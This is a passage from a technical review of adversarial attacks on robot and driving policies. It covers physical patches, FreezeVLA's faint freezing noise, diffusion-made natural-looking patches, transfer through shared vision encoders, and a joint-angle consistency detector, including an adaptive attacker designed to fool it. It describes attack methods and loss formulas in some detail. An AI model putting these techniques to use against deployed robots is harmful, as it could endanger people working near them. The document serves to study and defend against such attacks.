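In Wang and colleagues' 2024 study, a physical arm failed in just over 43% of 100 attempts with a largest-error patch, compared with up to 100% in simulation. This gap is hard to interpret because they don't report how often the arm failed without a patch. If it normally failed a quarter of its attempts, as OpenVLA does in LIBERO, many of the failures would have happened anyway.

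Two later experiments include that missing figure. The early-frames study used a printed patch 18 centimetres across. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) used a wrong-direction patch like the one in the 2024 study.

| Robot arm and task | Attempts | Success without patch | Success with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
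| UR10e, three tasks | 100 | Not given | Below 57% |
| ROKAE xMate, bottle into a pot | 50 per condition | 72% | 12% |
| ROKAE xMate, tiger from one bowl to another | 50 per condition | 58% | 8% |
| WidowX AI, duck into a bowl | 20 per condition | 95% | 25% |

In the last three rows, the patch removed 74% to 86% of the arm's normal successes, so a real camera doesn't protect a robot by itself. The attack may have been weaker on the UR10e because the patch wasn't adapted to that arm and camera. Printing, lighting and viewing angle can also weaken a patch. On the ROKAE arm, the researchers fixed the patch to a rigid support facing the camera, which is close to ideal for an attacker. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) instead wraps the pattern around a ball in the robot's workspace.

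None of these three experiments reports how a random printed pattern affects the real arm. That control matters because random patches aren't always as harmless as they were in the 2024 study. Liu and colleagues tested a 25-centimetre square patch on a simulated table, beneath an object the robot had to handle. They drew the patch in correct perspective for two cameras and let objects hide parts of it. A policy called FastWAM completed 95.5% of tasks without a patch, 62.3% with a random one and 32.5% with the best optimised one. The random patch alone caused a drop more than half as large as the optimised patch did.

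### Freezing the robot with faint noise

The patches so far are easy to see. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead changed the whole image by at most 4 grey levels per pixel (4/255, or 0.016). They aimed to make the model output a token meaning "stop" or "do nothing", whatever instruction the robot receives.

Freezing the robot helps the attacker because the view stays the same. An attack that moves the arm can change the view, and the noise may then no longer fit the picture. A motionless robot may also look as if it has finished its task or is waiting for a new one.

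The attacker knows the model's parameters but not the user's instruction, so the noise has to work for many instructions. The attacker starts with 20 and makes them harder to defeat by swapping influential words for synonyms. A swap stays only if it makes the robot no more likely to freeze. PGD then adjusts the image to freeze the robot on the whole set, and the attacker repeats both steps. In symbols, the attack looks for

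min over x′ of max over p₁ … p₂₀ of Σᵢ J(x′, pᵢ), with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where J is small when the model is likely to freeze on the image x′ and the instruction pᵢ. The synonym search doesn't always preserve the meaning. One instruction changed from "put the bowl on the scale" to "put the bowl on the see cable car".

The table shows how often an attacked image froze the model, averaged over four LIBERO suites.

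| Attack | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 8.3% | 0% |
| PGD with one instruction | 20.1% | 17.0% | 2.5% |
| PGD with 20 varied instructions | 70.1% | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| The same, with synonym swaps | 73.3% | 95.4% | 59.8% |

Most of the improvement came from using many instructions, and a smaller part came from the synonyms. Testing with PGD but without the varied instructions would have made these models look much safer than they are.

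On SpatialVLA, the *FreezeVLA* attack almost never worked with changes of 1 grey level, but it worked over 95% of the time with changes of 8. Huang and colleagues often halved Atari scores with changes of a quarter of a grey level. This doesn't show that the robot model is sturdier, because the Atari attack only had to push the agent off its preferred action, while the *FreezeVLA* attack has to produce a particular output when the instruction is unknown. *FreezeVLA* also measures how many images freeze the model, not how many tasks fail, and all its tests use simulated scenes.

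### A patch that looks like an ordinary picture

Most optimised patches look like colourful noise, which someone working near a robot might notice. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to make patches that look more natural. They started with an ordinary picture, partly covered it with noise, and used the model to remove the noise in 200 steps. At each step, they nudged the picture towards one that makes the robot take a chosen action, such as staying still. They also mixed in a little of the original picture's denoising path to keep the result from drifting too far from the original.

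The method also works without access to the model's parameters. In each round, the attacker tries 2,048 slightly different versions of the patch, checks which commands the model outputs for each, and adjusts the patch towards the versions whose commands are closest to the target. Over 100 rounds, one patch takes 204,800 queries. An attacker could run these on a copy of the model, but sending that many images to someone else's robot would be slow and conspicuous.

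In simulation, adversarial patches designed with full access to the model made OpenVLA fail every attempt. Patches designed only by querying the model made it fail 86% of attempts, or 79% when designed on real video. Another model, π0-FAST, failed every attempt under both kinds of access.

Putting the unaltered starting picture in view as a control raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%, so an ordinary poster in the wrong place could also cause failures. But that increase is far too small to explain the 86%.

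Han and colleagues also printed a patch and showed it to a real Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. The attack can therefore work on hardware, but they don't report the number of attempts, so its reliability is unknown.

### After the patch is gone

The Franka arm could carry on because it had stayed still, in a position from which it could finish the task. An arm that has moved the wrong way may not recover as easily. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, an adversarial patch shown for two seconds did far more lasting damage than random action errors of the same size.

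Neither a steady push in one direction nor a blocked view explains most of the damage from the adversarial patch, and the reason remains unknown. Random errors partly cancel out, so Wu and colleagues also tested errors of the same size that always pointed one way. The arm still recovered in 87.0% of LIBERO-Long episodes, compared with 36.2% after the adversarial patch. After a patch with random contents, which also blocks the view, it recovered in 95.7%.

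Every failed episode ran out of time, and no object left the workspace in any of them. These figures may therefore understate how often a robot with unlimited time would recover, although a real robot could also break something before it did.

The researchers then trained the policy on situations that earlier attacks had created, and switched to this version while a new patch was still in view. On LIBERO-Long, it succeeded in 47.4% of episodes if they switched after 0.4 seconds, but in only 20.5% if they waited two seconds. The original policy succeeded in 7.7%. Ordinary training on attacked images gave similar results, 48.7% and 21.8%. In these tests, the speed of the switch mattered more than the choice between the two training methods, though each run had only 26 episodes. All the tests used digital patches in simulation.

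### A second arm in the picture

In 2024, Wang and colleagues found that some of their patches resembled the joints of a robot arm, though the attack wasn't designed to produce that resemblance. They suggested that the model had been trained on too few robots and camera angles, which made it overly sensitive to the appearance of the arms it had seen.

Fu and colleagues proposed a more specific explanation, that the model may mistake the patch for its own gripper. To reach for a cup, the model has to locate both the cup and its gripper, so this mistake would make it plan the movement from the wrong starting point. Suppose the gripper is 20 centimetres to the left of the cup, and a patch that resembles a gripper is 10 centimetres to the right of it. A model that plans from the patch would move the real gripper left, away from the cup.

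Fu and colleagues designed their patch using a loss with two parts. The first makes the model's internal representation of the image differ from the normal one, especially in areas that normally receive the most attention. The second makes the patch resemble a robot arm by alternately matching it to words such as "robot" and "claw" and to the visual features of the real arm. Patches designed from real video raised the average failure rate of 12 simulated models from 13% without a patch to 63.7%.

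That success is weaker evidence for the explanation than it seems. The attack became much less effective without the first part of the loss, but that part gives some weight to every area of the picture, and the areas with the most attention include the target object as well as the arm. Wang, Li and Xu found that this attack changed the model's description of nearly the whole picture, so it may work partly by causing general disruption.

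A simpler test is to show the model another arm. Fu and colleagues used a plain picture of one as a patch. On one OpenVLA suite, the failure rate rose from 16% to 66%, compared with 27% for random noise. The average over all 12 models was only 23%, so most of them were not very sensitive to it. Wang, Li and Xu added a whole extra arm to the scene, with a much larger effect:

| Success rate | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
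|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, normal scene | 78% | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| OpenVLA, extra arm | 6% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| π0, normal scene | 95% | 95% | 93% | 85% |
| π0, extra arm | 59% | 61% | 36% | 25% |

This is close to a semantic attack because the picture shows two arms. A person controlling the robot might also hesitate, but could move one joint to see which arm responds.

Wang, Li and Xu also designed largest-error patches with a penalty for changing the model's description of the real arm. Increasing the penalty weakened the patches until they did about as much harm as random noise. This is the best evidence that disturbing the model's description of the real arm is part of how the attack works. It isn't conclusive, because image encoders mix information from all over the picture, so a penalty that protects the description of the arm may also limit what the patch can do elsewhere.

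### Checking the picture against the joints

A robot doesn't need a camera to know where its arm is. Sensors in the joints measure their angles, and a patch can't change those readings. Wang, Li and Xu use this for a defence, which they published in November 2026:

1. From the joint angles, the arm's dimensions and the camera's position, the defence calculates where the arm should appear in the picture.
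2. It compares each visual token with typical tokens for the arm and for the background, and gives the most arm-like tokens the largest weights. The weights add up to 1.
3. It measures how far the arm-like tokens are from the expected position of the arm.
4. If the distance is too large, it finds the parts of the picture that contribute most to the mismatch and makes the image encoders ignore them.

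The distance in the third step is

D = √( Σₖ wₖ dₖ² )

where wₖ is the weight of token k and dₖ is its distance from the nearest part of the expected arm. If three quarters of the weight is on the real arm and a quarter is on a patch 100 pixels away, D is √(0.25 × 10,000), or 50 pixels. With no patch, it should be close to zero.

The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it rates an attacked frame as more suspicious than a clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On OpenVLA, the defence averaged at least 0.99 against each of seven kinds of patch and 0.97 against the extra arm. Four of the five detectors that use only the picture scored between 0.50 and 0.53 against the extra arm, because it looks natural. The defence still scored at least 0.90 under changes in lighting and background.

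The defence also restored most of the robot's performance. Under the largest-error patch, it raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0% in every suite to between 45% and 75%, close to the normal level. On the real WidowX arm, the defence detected the patch in all 20 attempts, and the robot completed 16 of them. It completed 5 without the defence and 19 without a patch.

Wang, Li and Xu also tested an attacker who knows exactly how the detector works and designs the patch to fool it. This attacker adds D to the loss of the largest-error attack, so the patch must keep the mismatch small while still misdirecting the arm. When D had a small weight, the patch still worked but the detector caught it. Raising the weight made the patch harder to detect, but it then did little more harm than random noise.

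This is a better test than many defences get, but it covers only one kind of attack on one model, OpenVLA, in one LIBERO suite. The defence also depends on accurate camera calibration and trustworthy joint sensors.

Wang, Li and Xu acknowledge that the detector would also miss a patch that makes the model misjudge the cup but leaves its view of the arm intact. They expect such patches to need detailed knowledge of the task and to transfer poorly to other tasks. Liu and colleagues' patch would be a good test of that expectation, because an attacker can choose which object the robot mishandles by sliding the same patch under it. The defence's published tests don't include that patch.

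## Does the policy's architecture change how vulnerable it is?

Architecture affects which attacks work on a policy and whether a perturbation made for one policy also works on another, but no architecture that researchers have tested on images makes an ordinarily trained policy safe. The effect of architecture is hard to isolate because robot policies and Atari agents differ in their memory, outputs, vision encoders, sensors and training as well as their images, so the most useful experiments give different networks the same images.

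### Five policies with the same images

Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, came closest to a controlled experiment. They attacked five kinds of policy for a simulated robot arm. All five learned from human demonstrations, received 84 by 84 pixel images, and processed them with the same type of encoder, a ResNet-18. They differ in how they turn the encoded image into a motor command:

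- Plain behaviour cloning outputs a command directly.
- LSTM-GMM adds a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next.
- Implicit behaviour cloning scores many candidate commands and picks the best.
- Diffusion Policy starts with random commands and refines them step by step.
- VQ-BeT chooses from a learned set of short movements and then adjusts its choice.

The attacker computed a fixed pattern for each policy, limited to 16 grey levels, and added it to every frame. The table gives success rates over 150 episodes. In Lift the arm raises a cube, in Can it moves a drinks can to another bin, and in Square it fits a nut onto a rod.

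| Policy | Lift, no attack | Lift, attack | Can, no attack | Can, attack | Square, no attack | Square, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97% | 7% | 76% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| LSTM-GMM | 95% | 0% | 90% | 5% | 51% | 0% |
| Implicit | 76% | 69% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Diffusion | 100% | 47% | 97% | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| VQ-BeT | 100% | 41% | 97% | 1% | 59% | 2% |

Vulnerability varied a lot between policies on Lift, the easiest task. On Can and Square, every policy that could do the task almost always failed when attacked. The implicit policy looks robust on Lift, but it could hardly do Can or Square even without an attack, so its results there can't show whether it is robust.

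Kalra and colleagues suggest that comparing many candidate commands protects the implicit policy. The attack may also have worked better against some policies than others, because it was designed to increase each policy's own training loss, and a higher loss doesn't always mean a worse movement.

### Does memory help?

A standard Atari agent's four stacked frames cover about a quarter of a second, but a recurrent network can remember much more. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, argue that this longer memory should help under attack. An attacked agent no longer observes the true state, so its best action may depend on earlier observations. For example, if a ball appears at positions 10, 12 and 14 and then at 9, an agent with memory could work out that the last position is probably false.

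Researchers compared DQN with DRQN, a version of DQN with a recurrent layer, on two control tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and in Cartpole, a cart balances a pole. The recurrent agents were harder to attack in both. However, the inputs were short lists of positions and speeds rather than images, and there was only one trained DRQN agent per task, compared with three DQN agents.

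They also attacked Pong, with an attacker that learned by trial and error to move the ball or a paddle by one pixel in the agent's image. After 500 practice games, the attacker could drive the agent's score close to the minimum. But all the agents it attacked were DQN agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether memory would have helped with images.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, explain why memory might help with some attacks but not others. They built a small grid world in which the agent looked up its action in a table, so the attack could not exploit errors in a neural network. An attacker who could report a neighbouring square instead of the true one still made the agent walk into traps repeatedly. A policy that used its history could cope with this attack. Memory therefore helps when the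 observation is ambiguous, even if the agent interprets it without error.

An Atari agent's main problem is probably that its network misreads the pixels, as Zhang and colleagues also point out. Remembering earlier frames helps less if the network misread those too, especially when a fixed pattern alters every frame in the same way. They found that recurrent policies, which carry memory from one step to the next, were more robust on simulated walking robots, but those policies received joint positions and speeds and trained against an attacker that learned alongside them.

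On images, LSTM-GMM did no better than the plain policy. It was also the only one of the five that random noise hurt badly on Lift, where its success rate fell to 41%. LSTM-GMM also represents its commands differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

An attacker can even exploit a policy's memory. A false frame leaves a four-frame stack after four decisions, but its influence on a recurrent network can last longer. The attack that did the most harm to DreamerV3 in Pong was designed so that its effects would build up in this way.

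### A few actions or many

A Pong agent chooses between a handful of actions, so a small shift in its scores can turn "up" into "down". OpenVLA's 256 steps per command are much finer. If one command can move the gripper up to 5 centimetres forwards or backwards, each step is about 0.4 millimetres. An attack that shifts every command to a neighbouring step changes every output but barely moves the gripper off course. Over 100 commands, errors in the same direction could total about 4 centimetres, though the camera would show the arm drifting and a working policy would correct it.

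Dividing actions into fine steps helps only against an attacker who accepts any change in the output, however small. It didn't protect OpenVLA from the patches that Wang, Han and colleagues designed to cause the largest error.

Russo and Proutiere also found that agents with continuous commands were harder to attack. With the same attack budget of 0.07, MountainCar agents lost 30% of their performance when they chose from a few actions and 13% when they set the engine force continuously. This comparison changes both the learning algorithm and the task's controls, and again uses no images. Training can matter even when the network doesn't change. Huang and colleagues found DQN more fragile than A3C and TRPO on Atari, although the later Breakout results don't show the same ranking.

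They explain their result by smoothness. If a policy's action probabilities change by at most L for each unit of change in the input, then a perturbation of size ε can reduce the expected future reward by at most

2Lε / (1 − γ) · (R + γV)

where R is the largest reward in one step, V is the largest expected future reward, and γ is the discount on later rewards. A smoother policy has a smaller L, so an attacker can do less harm.

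The theorem doesn't quite fit the continuous agents it is meant to explain, because they always output one exact command. If an attack changes the force from 0.50 to 0.51, the probability of 0.50 drops from 1 to 0, the largest possible change. The formula therefore gives a tiny error the same weight as a huge one. It is still reasonable to think that small errors do less harm, but the formula would need to include the distance between commands to reflect this.

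Another approach is to limit how fast the network's outputs can change as its input changes. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) does this with a "Lipschitz" network. If the maximum rate is 1, changing every pixel by ε moves each action's score by at most ε, so the agent's choice can't change if the top score is more than 2ε above the next.

Limiting the rate isn't enough, as the three-pixel policy from the start of the report shows. Its score, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃, can change by six times ε. Dividing all the weights by six lowers the rate to 1, but it also shrinks the score from 0.1 to about 0.017, so the same perturbation still flips the decision. Training also has to give the best action a larger lead while keeping the rate within the limit.

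Evidence from attacks on written instructions also suggests that output format offers little protection. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, made small changes to instructions, such as misspelling "stove", to send an object to the wrong place. Their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven of nine VLA designs. The nine included models that output tokens, continuous commands or commands written as text. But an attack on text bypasses the camera, so the designs might rank differently under pixel attacks.

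### Can denoising remove an attack?

A diffusion policy denoises random numbers into a short sequence of commands in as many as 100 steps, each guided by the encoded image. This doesn't remove adversarial noise from the image, because the policy denoises only the commands. If an altered image makes a can appear 10 centimetres to the left, every step brings the planned movement closer to the wrong place.

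The long chain of steps does make some attacks harder to compute. Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, first tried the obvious method, which traces the gradient from the final commands back through the whole chain. They then found a shortcut that needs only one step. The attacker takes a good sequence of commands a, adds known noise n, and changes the image so that the network estimates the noise badly:

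maximise E‖ N(a + n, k, x + η) − n ‖²

N is the network's estimate of the noise at step k, x is the image, and η is the perturbation. To make the robot follow a particular bad sequence, the attacker replaces a with that sequence and minimises the error instead. The table shows results on Lift with a budget of 0.03, or about 8 grey levels.

| Attack | Time to compute | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
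| None, or random noise | – | 100% |
| Whole chain, any wrong movement | 70 seconds | 100% |
| Whole chain, chosen movement | 67 seconds | 52% |
| One step, any wrong movement | 1.8 seconds | 62% |
| One step, chosen movement | 1.3 seconds | 2% |

Anyone who had tried only the 70-second attack would have concluded that the policy was robust. In the last row, an attacker who recomputed the perturbation for each decision used half the budget and did far more harm than the attack that produced the diffusion policy's 47% in the five-policy experiment.

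More than a second per decision is slow for a moving robot. Fixed patterns avoid that delay, and they worked on harder tasks. One reduced the success rate on the Can task from 92% to 8%, and another reduced it on the Square task from 92% to 0%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack works by fooling the image encoder, because the attacked images changed its output much more than random noise did. This is plausible, but the image reaches the rest of the policy only through the encoder, so any successful attack has to change the encoder's output. The measurement doesn't show whether a different denoising network would tolerate the same change.

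One study compared two denoising networks on the same tasks, one convolutional and one a transformer (the type of network behind most language models). With a printed-style patch on the simulated table, the convolutional version kept more of its successes on Lift, Square and a tool-hanging task, while the transformer kept more on Can. Sometimes the presence of a patch mattered more than its pattern. On the tool-hanging task, a random patch alone cut the transformer's success rate from 86% to 12%.

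In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) changed the denoising procedure while keeping the tasks the same. They designed four patches, each meant to push a robot in one direction, and let a person steer the robot by switching between them. The patches covered a quarter of the image and could change each pixel by up to 64 grey levels. The table shows how often a patch pushed the robot's commands in the intended direction.

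| Procedure | Pushing a block | Delivery drone | Simulated navigation | Real wheeled robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 denoising steps | 98.5% | 99.5% | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| 3 to 8 denoising steps | 99.0% | 99.5% | 69.3% | 74.5% |
| Flow matching | 99.2% | 100% | 70.3% | 97.3% |

Flow matching, a related method, learns a direct path from random numbers to commands. Using 100 steps instead of a few made almost no difference. Flow matching was much easier to steer on the real robot, but about equally easy elsewhere.

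Even in the navigation tasks, where individual patches often failed, operators reached the attacker's destination every time. They could watch the robot and correct its course, so the attack didn't need every patch to work on every frame. The operators were four of the researchers, and the patches were inserted directly into the camera feed, so these results don't show how well a stranger with printed patches would do.

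### Shared vision encoders

An Atari agent usually learns to process images from scratch, whereas many robot policies start with a published encoder already trained on a huge collection of photographs. OpenVLA combines two of these, DINOv2 and SigLIP. An attacker without access to the robot's policy can download the same encoders and search for a patch that badly distorts their representation of a scene. Every robot that uses those encoders unchanged will receive the distorted representation.

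*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attacks image-reading chatbots by computing perturbations on CLIP ViT-L/14, a public encoder used in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. But robot developers often retrain the encoder along with the rest of the policy, so two policies that started with the same encoder may process images differently.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, tested how much similarity remains. They gave two robot models the same images and tried to predict one model's visual features from the other's with a simple linear formula. It explained about 65% of the variation. They then proved that, if such a formula fits well enough,

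change in the victim's features ≥ σ · (change in the substitute's features) − e

where e is the error of the formula and σ is the strength with which the weakest direction carries over. If σ is 0.5, e is 2, and a patch moves the substitute's features by 10, it must move the victim's by at least 3. The guarantee disappears when some direction barely carries over at all, and a good fit overall doesn't rule that out. Moving the features also doesn't guarantee a wrong action.

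Their patch covers 5% of the image. It pushes the features away from their normal values, draws the model's attention to itself, and resembles words like "put" and "left" in the model's internal representation. They designed it on OpenVLA and tested it on two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate model derived from OpenVLA, and on π0, which has a different design and training data.

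| Victim | No patch | Patch designed in simulation | Patch designed from real video |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all four LIBERO suites | 98.3% | 5.8% | 40.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a separate model for each suite | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

The patch transferred well to OpenVLA's close relatives and poorly to π0. A shared encoder could explain part of this, but not all of it, because π0 also descends from a model with a SigLIP encoder. Shared training data mattered too. The attackers designed the simulation patch on a model tuned for LIBERO-Long. Among the separate OpenVLA-OFT models, the one for LIBERO-Long succeeded in only 3% of attempts under attack, while the other three succeeded in 43% to 66%.

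The pattern on the patch may not have harmed π0 at all. The transfer tests don't include a random patch, and the drop from 92% to 86% could come from having any odd square in view.

The five policies from the start of this section use the same type of encoder, but their encoders were trained separately. Kalra and colleagues tried each policy's pattern on the others. On Square, the diffusion policy's pattern reduced the plain policy's success rate to 4%, but the plain policy's pattern left the diffusion policy's at 93%. On Lift, none of the patterns had much effect on the diffusion policy, including one computed on another diffusion policy. A pattern may therefore not transfer between policies with the same type of encoder, even if transfer works in the opposite direction.

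### Policies that predict what happens next

The patches in *One Patch, Many Policies* affected world action models much as they affected ordinary VLAs, although a world action model's predictions could make it harder to fool if a patched scene conflicted with them.

In that study, from November 2026, Liu and colleagues designed their patches on one world action model, FastWAM. They compared FastWAM's internal state just before it outputs its commands, with and without the patch, and made the two as different as possible:

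D = 1 − cos(h_patch, h_clean)

Here h is the internal state as a long list of numbers, and the cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The attacker doesn't have to choose a wrong movement, so one patch can serve for many tasks. The researchers tested it on four other policies without changing it. These are the success rates over 400 episodes in the same simulated scenes:

| Policy | No patch | Random patch under an object | Optimised patch under an object | Optimised patch at table centre |
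|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (world model) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% | 78.3% |
| LaWAM (world model) | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% | 81.3% |
| Cosmos Policy (world model) | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% | 74.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (VLA) | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| π0 (VLA) | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% | 50.5% |

The patch did the most damage to π0 and the least to OpenVLA-OFT, though both are VLAs. The patch's position mattered more than the type of policy. For FastWAM, even a random patch under the object did more harm than the optimised patch at the centre of the table.

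Placement may also help explain why π0 resisted the earlier patch. When Liu and colleagues redesigned that attack using FastWAM as the substitute model and put the patch under an object, π0's success rate fell to 49%. Because the model and position both changed, it's unclear how much each contributed.

All four policies learned the same LIBERO tasks, and each has to locate the object it is about to pick up. A patch right beneath that object may disrupt this step in any of them, which would explain why the attack transfers. A shared encoder is an unlikely explanation, because Cosmos Policy comes from a model that generates video, while π0 comes from one that describes images.

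A further test supports this. In six two-object tasks, the researchers moved the patch from under the first object to under the second. Only 7 of 300 attempts succeeded. In 265 of the 293 failures, the robot handled the first object correctly.

### Separate parts and safety rules

Self-driving software can be modular or end-to-end. *AD²* (2026) describes a modular system as one that detects objects, predicts their movement and then plans a route, and an end-to-end system as one that learns to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. In a modular system, an early mistake can affect the later parts, but those parts can also compensate for it. In the furniture experiments by Chen, Tu and colleagues, for example, the agent found a television that its detector usually missed.

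Many systems called end-to-end contain ordinary code that can overrule the network. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving agents, NEAT, TCP and Rails, in the CARLA simulator. They designed patches for a road, sign or building to make the car stop or steer out of its lane.

NEAT outputs a series of waypoints for the car to drive through, and TCP can do the same. A controller turns these into steering and acceleration. If the waypoints lead too far from the next GPS target on the route, a rule overrides their direction and the car steers towards the target. A patch can therefore fool the network completely without making the car leave its lane.

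Stopping the car was easier, and the same strategy often worked on different agents. An attacker can pull all the waypoints back towards the car, which makes the controller slow down. The GPS rule doesn't prevent this, because it was designed to correct steering mistakes and doesn't change the speed.

All three agents drove in the same simulator, but their networks, training and controllers differ, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one part. Running one agent with its GPS rule on and off would show the effect of that rule.

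### Other sensors

Most robot policies also receive information that a patch can't alter, such as joint angles, but this alone gives little protection. In the block-pushing task, Yin and colleagues left the robot's reading of its own position untouched, and their patches still pushed it in the direction they intended about 99% of the time. All five policies that Kalra and colleagues compared also had accurate readings from the arm.

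The readings give the arm's position but not the can's, so the policy still needs the camera to find the can. They become more useful when software explicitly checks the camera image against them, as in the defence by Wang, Li and Xu.

A second camera could help if the attacker could attack only one. The main experiments don't test this, because Kalra and colleagues altered the images from both cameras and Liu and colleagues put their patch in view of both. Attacking one camera at a time would show whether a policy can rely on the other.

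Depth is the only sensor with a direct comparison to colour. The comparison comes from the Habitat experiments, and its result is inconclusive because the attacks on depth and colour had different budgets.

Cars can combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Wong and colleagues list nine open-source CARLA agents, three of which (Transfuser, InterFuser and LAV) use lidar. All three are newer than NEAT and Rails, but the researchers didn't attack any of them.
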